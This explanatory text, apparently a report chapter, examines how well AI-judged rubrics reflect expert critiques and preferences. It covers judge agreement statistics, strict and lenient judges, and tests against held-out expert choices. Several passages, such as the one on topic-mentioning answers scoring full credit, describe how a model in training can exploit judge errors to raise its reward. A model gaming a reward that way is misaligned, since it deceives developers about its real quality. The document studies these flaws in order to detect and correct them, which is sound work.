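Yoshida and colleagues also had a model use the rubrics to revise deliberately poor documents, which is closer to what happens in training. After three rounds, the documents met an average of 3.41 more of the original criteria without a rubric, 4.03 more with the initial rubric, and 4.30 more with the refined one. Most of the improvement therefore needed no rubric, and in the education task the rubrics gave no benefit. The comments also came from the original criteria, so this experiment can't show whether an expert would have preferred the revised documents.

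A single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the rubrics, predicted the comments and judged the predictions in the main experiments. Two other models also predicted comments better with a rubric on three of the tasks, so it is less likely that Gemini was merely favouring its own writing. But Gemini remained the judge, and the researchers say its agreement with people on this task still needs checking. They also told the predicting model which passages the experts had commented on, so a rubric could do well in this test even if it would lead a model to criticise many passages an expert was happy with. Used as a training reward, such a rubric would penalise good writing.

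### Testing a rubric against later criticism

During training, a rubric scores outputs that no expert has criticised. Lee and colleagues tested how well their rubrics predicted new criticism by asking scientists to review AI-written follow-ups to their own papers after the rubrics were complete. For each original paper, the scientist received three follow-ups from different AI agents, in random order and without the agents' names. The scientists said whether each follow-up met its goal, what major weaknesses a reviewer would point out, and whether its quality and impact were close to those of the original paper.

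The researchers split the answers by hand into separate criticisms. They counted how many of these the rubrics addressed and how often the judge, GPT-6 Astra, agreed with the scientist on the ones they did. The percentages below pool all the criticisms, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Question | Criticisms | Coverage | Matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the goal | 41 | 100% (91–100%) | 100% (91–100%) |
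| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% (83–100%) | 83% (70–92%) |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 75% (52–100%) | 64% (50–80%) |

The last column includes only criticisms that the rubrics covered. Multiplying its values by coverage gives the share of all criticisms that the rubric addressed and the judge got right. That share is 78% for major weaknesses and 48% for quality and impact. The intervals are wide, so the drop from one question to the next is more certain than the exact percentages.

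Coverage is higher when each paper counts equally, at 97% for weaknesses and 89% for quality and impact. The pooled figures are lower because the rubrics missed the most on the papers the scientists commented on most. Developers who report only a per-output average could therefore overlook the outputs their rubric covers least well.

The perfect result for meeting the goal is less impressive than it sounds, because none of the 135 AI-written papers in the benchmark met all the scientists' conditions, and a judge that often finds failures will often agree with critics. Since the study counted criticisms, it doesn't show how often the judge failed a paper on something the scientist considered satisfactory. Some of the mismatches on the other questions may be noise, because the judge gave the same rating in all four repeated runs on only about 90% of items.

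These rubrics came from conditions that scientists stated in advance, not from critiques, but the same design would be easy to apply to critiques. Developers could distil a rubric from one batch of critiques, ask the same experts to criticise new outputs, and measure coverage and verdict agreement on the new criticisms. The results might well be worse than in this study, where the scientists had thought about what success required and had corrected the rubrics themselves.

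Most of the criticisms of quality and impact that the rubrics missed or misjudged required subjective evaluation. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story" and don't guide the reader through the findings. Lee and colleagues doubt that any rubric item could capture this well and leave such judgments to expert reviewers.

### Searching for omissions

New expert criticism is expensive, so developers may first look for gaps in a rubric by writing outputs designed to expose them. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) does this with rubrics that a language model writes from a prompt and sample answers. In negative probing, a model writes bad answers whose faults the rubric might not cover. In completeness probing, it writes an answer meant to satisfy every item. Another model, which sees only the prompt and the answer, lists what is wrong or missing. Any relevant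 fault the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new item.

Some of the new items do harm, so the researchers prune items after these steps. They calculate each item's edge, which is its pass rate among a stronger model's answers minus its pass rate among a weaker model's. They remove items with an edge below −0.10, as well as items that a language model flags because a weak or evasive answer could satisfy them.

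To evaluate the method, they ranked answers from eight models with the generated rubric and again with an expert-written one, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation, averaged over four benchmarks, began at 0.364. Two simpler ways of improving coverage, borrowing items from unused drafts and checking for each explicit requirement in the prompt, left it almost unchanged at 0.362. Negative probing raised it to 0.388, completeness probing to 0.395, and pruning to 0.408. A second round of adding and pruning raised it to 0.428. Probing with answers evidently revealed gaps that rereading the prompt did not, but even the final correlation is modest.

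More items did not always make a better rubric. Pooling all five drafts for each prompt produced rubrics that averaged 103 items and had a correlation of 0.402. The finished rubrics had about 32 items and a higher correlation. Pruning can also make rubrics worse. In the first round, it lowered the correlation on a benchmark of consumer tasks from 0.376 to 0.354.

One medical example shows how an added item can reverse a ranking. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling and is struggling to breathe, and asks about over-the-counter medicine. On the physicians' criteria, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer scored 0.338 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scored 0.208. Claude's answer also scored higher on the first draft of the generated rubric, by 0.042. The system then added four items, one of which required the answer not to state with certainty whether the condition was anaphylaxis,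 a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude's answer failed that item because it called the condition anaphylaxis, while Gemini's passed because it said the condition could be anaphylaxis. With the four items added, Gemini's answer led by 0.024. After pruning removed this item and six others, Claude's led again, by 0.056.

None of the physicians' criteria for this case mentioned diagnostic certainty, although a warning against overconfident diagnosis sounds like something a doctor might write. In a rubric distilled from critiques, a traceability check could flag an item like this before training. But if a doctor had once criticised an overconfident diagnosis of a mild rash, the item would be traceable and still wrong for an emergency.

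Tkachenko and colleagues use language models as reviewers throughout, so their probes can find only the faults that those models detect. For the final probe, developers could instead have an expert critique an output that a model wrote and the judge scored as meeting every item. Any serious complaint would reveal either a concern missing from the rubric or an item that the judge applies too leniently.

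### Why high coverage is not enough

A rubric can contain all the right criteria and still predict an expert's comments poorly. In the biology task that Yoshida and colleagues used, the refined rubric scored a perfect 10 for both recall and precision but only 2.75 for predicting comments. Part of the gap may come from details specific to each document, which no general rubric could supply. Even so, the recall and precision scores did not show how poorly the rubric would predict which concern applied to a particular passage.

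A criterion can also misrepresent the comment it came from. One of the rubrics for research proposals includes a criterion about claims without citations. Its first example is a reviewer's objection that a student had strayed from the subject of enlarging medical image collections to the general benefits of accurate diagnosis. The comment doesn't mention citations, and the student could satisfy the criterion by adding a citation while leaving the digression in place. The same example appears in the final version, so refinement did not correct the mistake. A traceability check would also miss it if it only tested whether each criterion had a real comment attached.

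Distortion can also occur when the judge applies an item. In one of the follow-ups that Lee and colleagues studied, a scientist objected that the paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. Two rubric items addressed this, one on whether published research supported the method's motivation and the other on how substantively the paper engaged with that research. The judge assessed both favourably because the paper compared its method with several named alternatives. The scientist didn't dispute that the paper made these comparisons, but did dispute that they explained why the method took its particular form. Careful expert editing may not prevent this. A scientist had already revised what appears to be the first of these items, but only to widen the range of literature it accepted.

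In both cases, the rubric item covers the same subject as the criticism but requires something else. Developers can check for this distortion by making the smallest change to an output that would satisfy the expert who criticised it, then scoring the output again. The reward should rise, but under the three-item rubric for the feverish baby, neither of the first doctor's suggested changes would raise it. This test shows whether the rubric rewards what the expert asked for, while the rewritten notes that Zhou and colleagues used show whether the judge enforces a question as written. The expert should confirm that each change answers the criticism, and the rest of the output should stay the same, because a longer or more polished version could earn points for other reasons.

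## How reliably a judge scores single rubric items

A rubric item affects training only through the judge's verdicts, so an item that states exactly what an expert meant can still reward the wrong outputs if the judge applies it differently. In the rubric for the feverish baby, "says the baby needs same-day care" is worth 5 of the 8 points. Suppose an answer tells the parent to see a doctor today if the fever hasn't come down by lunchtime. The doctor behind the item would mark the item unmet, because the baby needs to be seen whether or not the fever comes down. A judge that accepts any mention of seeing a doctor today would mark it met. If the answer meets the other two items, that one verdict raises the reward from 3/8 to 8/8.

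Clearer wording could prevent this error, but some errors occur even when the wording is explicit. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim had judges score invented answers against a HealthBench criterion that an answer fails if it asks the user for more information. One answer consisted entirely of questions to the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer failed, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also recorded it as met, without an explanation. The criterion stated which verdict to record, so the models apparently treated finding the fault as meeting the criterion. Rubrics distilled from critiques may contain many such items, since experts often complain about what an answer should have avoided.

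Developers can measure how often a judge is wrong by asking experts to grade the same items on the same outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The experts who wrote the critiques are the best graders, because another expert might misunderstand an item in the same way as the judge.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. Here are 100 invented pairs of verdicts:

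| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Expert: unmet | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Raw agreement between the judge and this expert is 85%, only five points above the 80% that a judge would get by marking every item as met.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the raw agreement, and *p_e* is the agreement expected if the judge and the expert each marked their usual share of items as met but chose those items independently. In the example, *p_e* is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71, so kappa is 0.14/0.29, or about 0.48. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that marks everything as met scores 0.

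Macro F1 treats the two verdicts separately and then averages the results. For each verdict, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that match the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's verdicts of that kind that the judge also gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For "met", precision is 75/85 and recall is 75/80, which gives an F1 of 0.91. For "unmet", precision is 10/15 and recall is 10/20, which gives an F1 of 0.57. The macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.74. A judge that marked every item "met" would have a macro F1 of 0.44.

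Neither summary shows the direction of the errors. This judge accepted half of the items that the expert considered unmet, and a model in training could exploit that. Developers should therefore report all four counts in the table. They also need enough unmet items to estimate this error rate precisely. With only 20, the 95% confidence interval around the 50% figure runs from about 30% to 70%, so developers may want to seek out outputs that experts are likely to fail.

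### Comparisons with experts

In 2025, HealthBench compared an AI judge's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on whether medical answers met particular criteria. Later benchmarks repeated this kind of check in other fields.

*PRBench* had two experts and several AI judges grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 legal and financial tasks. Each grader marked every rubric item as present or absent. The paper then compared each judge with both experts, and the experts with each other.

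*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on much longer outputs, the reports that AI agents write after searching the web. Nine annotators graded 303 reports from three commercial agents. The rubrics' writers and reviewers had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose subjects they knew, but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to questions about Chinese law. Three legal experts scored six models' answers to 50 questions, and the researchers compared the experts' scores with those of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small judge model.

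| Study | Field | Kappa, judge and expert | Macro F1, judge and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medicine | | 0.709 |
| *PRBench*, two best judges | Law and finance | 0.60–0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Research reports | | 0.72–0.76 |
| Chen and colleagues | Chinese law | 0.589 | |

The two experts in *PRBench* agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589 and a macro F1 of 0.813, so the best judges agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. Similar averages don't show that the judges and the experts erred on the same items, since two experts may differ over borderline cases while a judge repeatedly misapplies one type of item. The choice of judge also mattered, as Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a kappa of only 0.535. On research reports, Sharma and colleagues found that their judges fell 12 to 17 percentage points below the best agreement among people.

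The legal study also shows why raw agreement can mislead. Its judge agreed with the experts on 79.36% of items, less than the 85% in the invented example, yet its kappa was higher. Chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, was about 50%, compared with 71% in the example. The study's verdicts must have been more evenly divided between met and unmet, so the judge was less likely to match the experts by chance.

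The medical task still appears to be hard for newer judges. Han and Kim had five judges available in 2026 grade a sample from HealthBench, and the judges' majority verdict had a macro F1 of 0.681 against the physicians' majority verdict. The sample and prompts differed from those in the original check, and most of the judges were small models or ran with little reasoning, so this isn't evidence that judges have gotten worse. Disagreement among the physicians also limits how high any judge can score.

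Experts wrote the items in all of these studies, usually under rules meant to make them easy to judge. *PRBench* and *LexRubric* both required each item to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information needed to grade it. Chen and colleagues removed questions whose rubrics did not separate strong models from weak ones even after revision, leaving 649 of the 872 that experts had annotated. Items distilled from critiques begin as remarks about one output and may be harder to apply to others, so a judge may score them less reliably.

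Judges and people agree less when rubric items allow partial credit. When Sharma and colleagues let graders mark items as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, macro F1 fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of the drop is expected because random guessing between evenly balanced verdicts scores about 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. The rest suggests that people and judges disagree about what counts as "partial". Partial credit also gives training more gradations to learn from. A developer who wants to keep them could split the item into two yes-or-no items and check agreement on each.

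### Strict and lenient judges

The clearest example of one-sided errors comes from Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that a language model had extracted from published papers. To evaluate it, they recruited machine-learning experts, three for each of 100 research goals, who graded the rubric items for one plan from the trained model and one from the model before training. Three AI judges graded the same items. In each cell of this table, the figure for the trained model's plans comes first:

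| Judge | "Satisfied" verdicts confirmed | "Violated" verdicts confirmed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34%, 31% | 96%, 98% | 0.13, 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46%, 49% | 89%, 91% | 0.17, 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 29%, 22% | 95%, 98% | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Majority of the three | 35%, 32% | 97%, 98% | 0.14, 0.16 |

The judges almost always confirmed a failure that the experts had found, but they rejected most of the items that the experts considered satisfied. The grading procedure probably explains much of this. For each item, the judge had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary, and list any violations. An item counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. The experts tended to mark an item as satisfied if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.

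One item required a system for improving software documentation to handle many tools without using much more computing power. If a plan proposed processing the tools in batches but gave no details, an expert could reasonably mark the item as satisfied, and the judge could reasonably mark it as unsatisfied because the plan was too vague. The item's wording is clear enough, but it doesn't specify how much detail a plan needs. The experts hadn't written these items, so their reading isn't necessarily the right one. With a rubric distilled from critiques, the developers could ask the critic which reading was intended.

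The effect of strictness on the reward is easy to calculate when all items have equal weight. Let *p* be the share of items that an output meets according to the expert. Let *s* be the share of those items that the judge confirms, and *f* the share of unmet items that it wrongly accepts. The average reward is then:

$$E[R] = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)p$$

For the majority of the three judges on the trained model's plans, *s* is about 0.35 and *f* about 0.03. A plan that meets 8 of 10 items would receive 0.286 on average, and a plan that meets 6 would receive 0.222. The gap between the two plans is therefore 0.064, compared with 0.20 under the expert's scoring. Leniency also narrows the gap. The judge in the invented table, with *s* at 0.94 and *f* at 0.50, would give the two plans about 0.85 and 0.76.

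A uniform shift or shrinkage of the rewards would do no harm by itself, because the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. But verdicts vary from item to item, and a smaller difference between plans is more easily lost in that variation. If errors on different items were independent, the strict judges would score the better plan higher about 64% of the time and the lenient judge about 72%, counting ties as half.

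Errors that depend on how an output is written do more harm. Suppose one answer makes 7 of 10 required claims and doesn't mention the topics of the other 3. Another makes 5 and mentions the topics of the other 5 without making the claims. An expert would score them 0.7 and 0.5. A judge that accepts any mention of the topic would score them 0.7 and 1.0. Mahmoud and colleagues observed this error in practice. Training on such scores would teach the model to mention topics without making the required claims.

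A model can also appear to improve because the judge is less strict with its outputs after training. In the study of research plans, the majority of judges confirmed 34.9% of the items that experts considered satisfied in the trained model's plans, and 31.6% in the initial model's. If the experts had considered 80% of items satisfied in both sets of plans, those error rates alone would have put the trained model almost 3 points ahead. The difference may be chance, since Gemini's verdicts showed the opposite pattern. The experts did consider more of the trained model's items satisfied, 79.8% against 73.8%. Developers can check for this problem by measuring the judge's errors separately on outputs from before and after training.

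Strictness can still help, because if a judge accepts nearly everything, few items distinguish one output from another and the model has little to learn from. Goel and colleagues also trained a model with a judge that checked only whether the plan addressed each item. AI judges preferred plans from the model trained with the full, stricter procedure in 69.1% of comparisons, but they rated those plans less feasible, and an expert might have preferred simpler ones.

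### Judges that agree with themselves and each other

A judge may give different verdicts when it grades the same output twice. Lee and colleagues had their judge, GPT-6 Astra, answer each rubric question four times and averaged the results, which reduces this noise.

Han and Kim measured how consistently five judges scored the same item, using the share of repeated pairs in which the verdict differed. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, this share ranged from 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 8.6% for GPT-6 Luna. On news summaries, mostly scored from 1 to 5, it ranged from 2.2% to 24.6% for the same two models. At Luna's rate on HealthBench, about two verdicts on a rubric of 20 equally weighted items would change between runs, enough to move the reward by up to 0.1. A model could then be trained on this noise as if it were a difference between outputs. Haiku was consistent partly because the researchers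 turned off the randomness in its output. A consistent judge can still be wrong, and Haiku was one of the two models that recorded the answer made up of questions as meeting a criterion against asking questions.

A better check is to change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes with it. In the reversed-criterion test by Bagaria and colleagues, the small judge Qwen2.5-7B usually kept its verdict after the item's meaning was reversed. They also kept the item fixed and varied the answer. For each of 493 HealthBench items, a language model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the item and another meant to violate it. The judge reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated the item as intended, and a stronger judge could do much better. Still, this test would catch a judge that marked every item as met, a failure that checking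 the judge's agreement with itself would miss.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the rubric item alone. It did better than chance, and some of its scores exceeded 0.8. That could mean only that some items are easier to satisfy than others. The reversal tests are more informative because each compares two verdicts on the same item or the same answer, so differences in difficulty between items can't explain the failures.

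Agreement among judges is also weak evidence that they agree with experts. The three judges that Goel and colleagues used had kappas of 0.37 to 0.42 with each other on whether items were satisfied, compared with 0.10 to 0.25 with the experts. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first set covers outputs from many more models. In the study of Chinese law, other AI judges put 98.7% to 99.4% of pairs of models in the same order as the main judge, while the experts did so for 90%. But the comparison between judges covered 18 models, including some weak enough to be easy to rank, while the experts ranked only six.

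*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* makes a fairer comparison by correlating one individual's scores with another's, because the average of several people is less noisy and therefore easier to match. Five judges and three people scored the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the average correlation was 0.356 between two judges and 0.357 between two people, but only 0.207 between a judge and a person. On task quality, which had more checkable requirements, the correlation between a judge and a person was 0.418. These were general quality scales, not itemised rubrics, but the same gap could arise on any item that requires taste or cultural knowledge.

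### Why shared errors survive averaging

Using several judges helps when their errors are independent. If three judges each wrongly accept 20% of unmet items, independently of one another, a majority vote will wrongly accept only 10.4%. If they all wrongly accept the same items, the majority vote will still wrongly accept 20%. For instance, if all three judges count mentioning a topic as meeting the item, each will give a score of 1.0 to the example answer that mentions 5 topics without making the required claims, and the average will also be 1.0.

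A majority vote can reduce accuracy if each judge is wrong more often than right. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the judges agreed with the experts on only 29% to 46% of the items that the experts considered satisfied in the trained model's plans. A majority vote confirmed 35% of these items, compared with about 30% expected if the judges' errors had been independent.

For scores on a scale, a standard formula gives the correlation between one person's scores and the average of *k* judges:

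$$r_k = r_{JP}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r_{JJ}}}$$

Here *r_JP* is the correlation between one judge and one person, and *r_JJ* is the correlation between two judges. The formula assumes that the judges' scores vary by similar amounts. With the figures for linguistic acceptability, the average of five judges would have a correlation of about 0.30 with a person. An unlimited number of judges would reach only 0.35, because averaging removes only the quirks that the judges don't share. The average of five people would reach 0.51 with another person.

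Mixing judges from different companies may reduce this problem. In Han and Kim's study, three Claude models agreed with each other more than three small models from different companies did (a kappa of 0.71 against 0.58 on news summaries, and 0.41 against 0.38 on HealthBench). A developer who used only one company's models might therefore overestimate their reliability. But the two groups also differed in model size, which may explain part of the gap.

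### Improving the verdicts

The easiest remedy is to add short examples to rubric items. When Sharma and colleagues did this for yes-or-no grading, macro F1 rose by 0.01 to 0.03. Critiques are a good source of examples because each one is about an actual output.

Having a language model elaborate the items hurt the judge's performance far more than the examples helped. In the same study, adding qualifiers and examples to the items lowered macro F1 from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, little better than guessing, probably because the additions changed what the items required. Han and Kim told their rewriting model not to add requirements, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three of their datasets. Developers commonly use a language model to turn critiques into items, so they should compare the judge's verdicts before and after any such rewriting.

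The instructions around the items also affect how well a judge scores them. Replacing Han and Kim's prompt with HealthBench's official grading prompt lowered macro F1 by 0.062, even though the official prompt asks the judge to explain its verdict. Goel and colleagues found that small judges were too lenient, so they told their training judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading the items. This brought its verdicts closer to those of larger models such as Claude 4 Sonnet. But Claude agreed with experts on only about a third of the items they considered satisfied, so moving closer to it wasn't necessarily an improvement. A developer should tune a judge's strictness against expert verdicts.

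Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses and a small number of human verdicts to settle their meaning. In their experiment, having a language model rewrite the disputed clauses without human verdicts worked no better than having it rewrite the same number of other clauses. Agreement with people was slightly higher on all three datasets when the model rewrote the other clauses, although the differences were small enough to be chance. When a clause has two possible readings, a model can't determine from the judges' verdicts alone which one the experts intended.

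Another approach, CalibratedRubric (2026), uses agreement among judges to estimate how measurable each item is, then drops the least measurable ones. According to Han and Kim, this raised agreement with human verdicts on JudgmentBench, the benchmark of legal work. The method needs no expert labels, which makes it attractive for rubrics with thousands of items.

However, filtering can remove important parts of an expert's critique. If judges couldn't agree on whether an answer about the feverish baby "gives the urgent advice first", perhaps because some counted an opening sentence of sympathy against it, the filter would remove the doctor's main complaint, making the rubric more reliable but less faithful to the critique. The doctor could instead say whether a sentence of sympathy matters, and the developers could add that to the item. The filter would also keep any item that all the judges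 misapply in the same way, so developers should check some of the items with high agreement.

A set of expert verdicts can also correct a judge's average score. Rearranging the earlier formula gives an estimate of the share of items that the expert would consider met:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{R - f}{s - f}$$

In the invented table, the judge marked 85% of items as met. With *s* at 0.9375 and *f* at 0.50, the corrected share is 0.35/0.4375, or 80%, which matches the expert's total. The correction is useful for reporting a model's performance, provided the error rates still hold for its current outputs. It can't fix a training reward, because applying the same correction to every output doesn't change their order.

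Changing the order requires better verdicts on particular items. When each prompt has its own rubric, an item may appear only once, which isn't enough to measure the judge's accuracy on it. Developers could instead group similar items, such as those about faults to avoid, the order of the advice or the amount of detail, and have experts grade a sample from each group. If the judge does badly on one group, developers can rewrite those items, try another judge or have people grade them.

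## Testing rubric scores against held-out expert preferences

Even if the judge scores every item about the feverish baby correctly, the rubric can favour an answer the doctor would reject, because no item covers the order of the advice. Developers can detect this by showing experts pairs of new outputs and checking whether the rubric gives a higher score to the one they prefer in each pair. This tests the items, weights and judge together.

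### What to hold out

Developers should set test material aside before anyone drafts the rubric. If the rubric came from critiques of answers about one feverish baby, new answers about the same baby are an easy test, because the criterion "says the baby needs same-day care" still applies. Holding out whole prompts shows whether the rubric also works for a burn or a rash. When each prompt has its own rubric, developers can hold out other answers to that prompt, but the result won't show how well their method of writing rubrics would work on new prompts.

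If the doctor who wrote the critiques also makes the test choices, high agreement shows that the rubric reflects that doctor's views. Testing against held-out doctors, who wrote no critiques, shows whether others share those views, so developers should report the two results separately.

Experts can explain their test choices to help developers diagnose failures, but those explanations must stay out of the rubric, the weights and the judge's instructions. If developers revise the rubric after seeing the results, they need new pairs for the next test.

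In the Vanguard study, Bansal and colleagues derived their rubric from 100 graded rewrites and then tested it on the same rewrites, although they describe the expert labels as held out. They also used those labels as examples in the judge's prompt. They checked whether the rubric scored strong rewrites above weak ones, such as exact copies of the question, and whether it ranked rewrites in the experts' preferred order. They report no agreement figure, and a good result would mainly show that the rubric fits the examples it came from.

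The choice of pairs also affects how hard the test is. Training may compare outputs that differ only slightly. Pairs that match a strong model's output with a weak model's are easier to rank, so they can make a rubric look more useful than it is. Experts should see the two outputs in each pair in random order, without the rubric or its scores.

### Agreement, ties and rankings

The basic result is preference agreement, the share of expert choices in which the chosen output gets the higher score. Rubrics with few items often give both outputs the same score, and a common solution is to count each tie as half a match:

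$$\text{preference agreement} = \frac{C + T/2}{N}$$

Here *C* is the number of pairs in which the rubric gives the expert's choice the higher score, *T* is the number of tied scores, and *N* is the total number of pairs. Suppose a rubric matches the expert on 110 of 200 pairs, contradicts the expert on 50 and ties on 40. Its agreement is 65%, with each tie counted as half a match. Leaving out the ties would raise this to 69%, and counting them as failures would lower it to 55%, so developers should also report the number of ties. If experts may say they have no preference, developers should count those pairs separately.

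When experts rank more than two outputs for a prompt, developers can compare the whole ranking with the rubric's. Spearman's rank correlation does this by using *d*, the difference between an output's positions in the two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If there are no ties, the rank correlation is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With only three outputs, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation to 0.5. Developers should calculate the correlation separately for each prompt and then average them. Pooling scores from different prompts could produce a high correlation just because some questions are easier to answer well, and those differences don't help a model learn which answers to the same question are better.

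### Sampling error and expert disagreement

A test on a few hundred pairs gives only a rough estimate. If a rubric agrees with experts on a share *p* of *N* independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The margin of error for 70% agreement on 200 pairs is about 6 points either way. With 100 pairs, the number of rewrites in the Vanguard study, it would be 9 points.

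Several pairs from one prompt provide less information than the same number from different prompts, because the rubric may succeed or fail on all of them for the same reason. If the 200 pairs came from 20 prompts and results within a prompt had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would grow to nearly 9 points. Developers can estimate this margin by repeatedly resampling whole prompts. To generalise beyond the experts in the test, they also need to resample experts.

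Disagreement among experts limits how often a rubric can agree with them. Suppose that on every pair, each expert independently has an 80% chance of choosing the output that most experts prefer. Two experts would then agree 68% of the time, since both would pick the majority's choice in 64% of cases and the other output in 4%. A rubric that always matched the majority would agree with an individual expert 80% of the time, more often than the experts agree with one another, even if it captured nothing beyond the majority's preference.

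The same disagreement makes differences between rubrics look smaller. A rubric that matched the majority on 90% of these pairs would agree with individual experts on 74%, only 6 points below a rubric that always matched the majority. Developers can estimate the limit by asking several experts to judge some of the same pairs and comparing each expert with the majority of the others.

### Comparing the rubric with the full critiques

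Agreement may be low because the critiques never contained what the experts cared about, because the rubric left it out, or because the judge misapplied the rubric. The agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes. To isolate what was lost in condensing the critiques, developers can have the same judge evaluate the same held-out pairs once with the full critiques and once with the rubric. A third run with neither measures how often the judge agrees with the experts unaided.

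Here are invented results for 200 pairs:

| What the judge receives | Preference agreement |
|---|---|
| Neither | 62% |
| Rubric | 69% |
| Full critiques | 74% |

The critiques improve agreement by 12 points and the rubric improves it by 7, so the rubric retains about 58% of the benefit. This percentage becomes unstable when the critiques improve agreement only slightly.

The 5-point gap between the rubric and the critiques could also be due to chance. Both runs use the same pairs, so the gap's uncertainty depends on the pairs where only one run matches the expert. If only the critique run matches the expert on 28 pairs and only the rubric run does on 18, the margin of error is about 6.6 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take nearly 1,000 pairs.

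Several other differences can affect the gap:

- **Length of the guidance.** A large collection of critiques may be too long for the judge to use well, so a rubric could win simply by being shorter. Giving the judge only the most relevant critiques avoids this but also tests how well someone selected them.
- **Examples.** Critiques often describe particular outputs, which helps the judge understand what a complaint means. Attaching the same examples to the rubric would show how much of the gap comes from losing them.
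- **The form of the verdict.** The judge may read the critiques and make one overall choice, but score the rubric item by item for a formula to add up. The gap then includes losses from splitting and adding. Developers can avoid this by having the judge make one overall choice in both runs, then testing the weighted sum separately.
- **Leaks.** A critique of one of the two test outputs may reveal which one the expert chose.

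*PReMISE* had judges either read the rubric and choose, or score each criterion before choosing. The method made only a modest difference, and for the paper's best rubrics, scoring first changed accuracy by 0 to 1.2 points, depending on the judge. The judge made the final choice in both cases, so the comparison didn't test a fixed weighted sum of the criterion scores.

Studies already commonly run a judge without guidance for comparison. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) found that rubrics derived from people's choices between images raised three judges' agreement with human preferences by 1.7 to 6.3 points. GPT-5's agreement, for example, rose from 72.4% to 76.1% on one set of generated images. The rubrics therefore helped, but measuring how much they left out would require comparing them with the full explanations behind people's choices.

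### How lawyers' choices differed from their rubric scores

A rubric can fail to reflect expert preferences even when experts apply it. In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues asked 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience to evaluate work on 30 tasks. The tasks came from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey and included drafting counterarguments to a brief and revising a clause in a client's favour.

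Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs intended to be excellent, good or intermediate. The prompts asked for the same level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 outputs for each task and level so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad output. On each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs with the rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

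| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Average win rate for the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Tied rubric scores count as half a win. The pairwise choices have a rank correlation of 0.908, much higher than their 66.9% win rate might suggest, because the researchers pooled the lawyers' choices before calculating the correlation. Each pair of levels on each task had about 17 choices. If each choice independently had a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the majority would favour it about 93% of the time. An individual choice is therefore much less reliable than the correlation implies.

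Pooling more rubric scores would not necessarily help. The average would settle on whatever order the rubric produces, even if that order is wrong.

Most rubric items did little to separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs of different levels on items that award points, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the higher-level output won only 53% to 57% of the time. Still, in a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items concerned qualities that the prompts had varied, mostly completeness. The items may have separated the levels poorly because two memos can both mention a required point but analyse it with very different skill.

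Deductions explain little of the lawyers' results, but they mattered when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. It awarded excellent outputs more points than intermediate ones, an average of 10.3 compared with 9.4, but it also deducted more from them, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.9. Removing deductions increased the share of tasks on which excellent work outscored intermediate work from 37% to 83%. In a wider test, all eight AI judges recovered the intended order better by comparing outputs than by scoring them with the rubric.

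Legal experts had written these rubrics in advance, and other experts had reviewed them. A rubric based on critiques of the outputs might capture differences that these rubrics missed. But it could have the same weakness if its items check only whether a point is present.

Two lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time, and a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases. A rubric that always favoured the level most lawyers preferred would therefore match an individual lawyer's choice about two thirds of the time. This limit could be higher if the lawyers all judged the same outputs, but they usually saw different versions.

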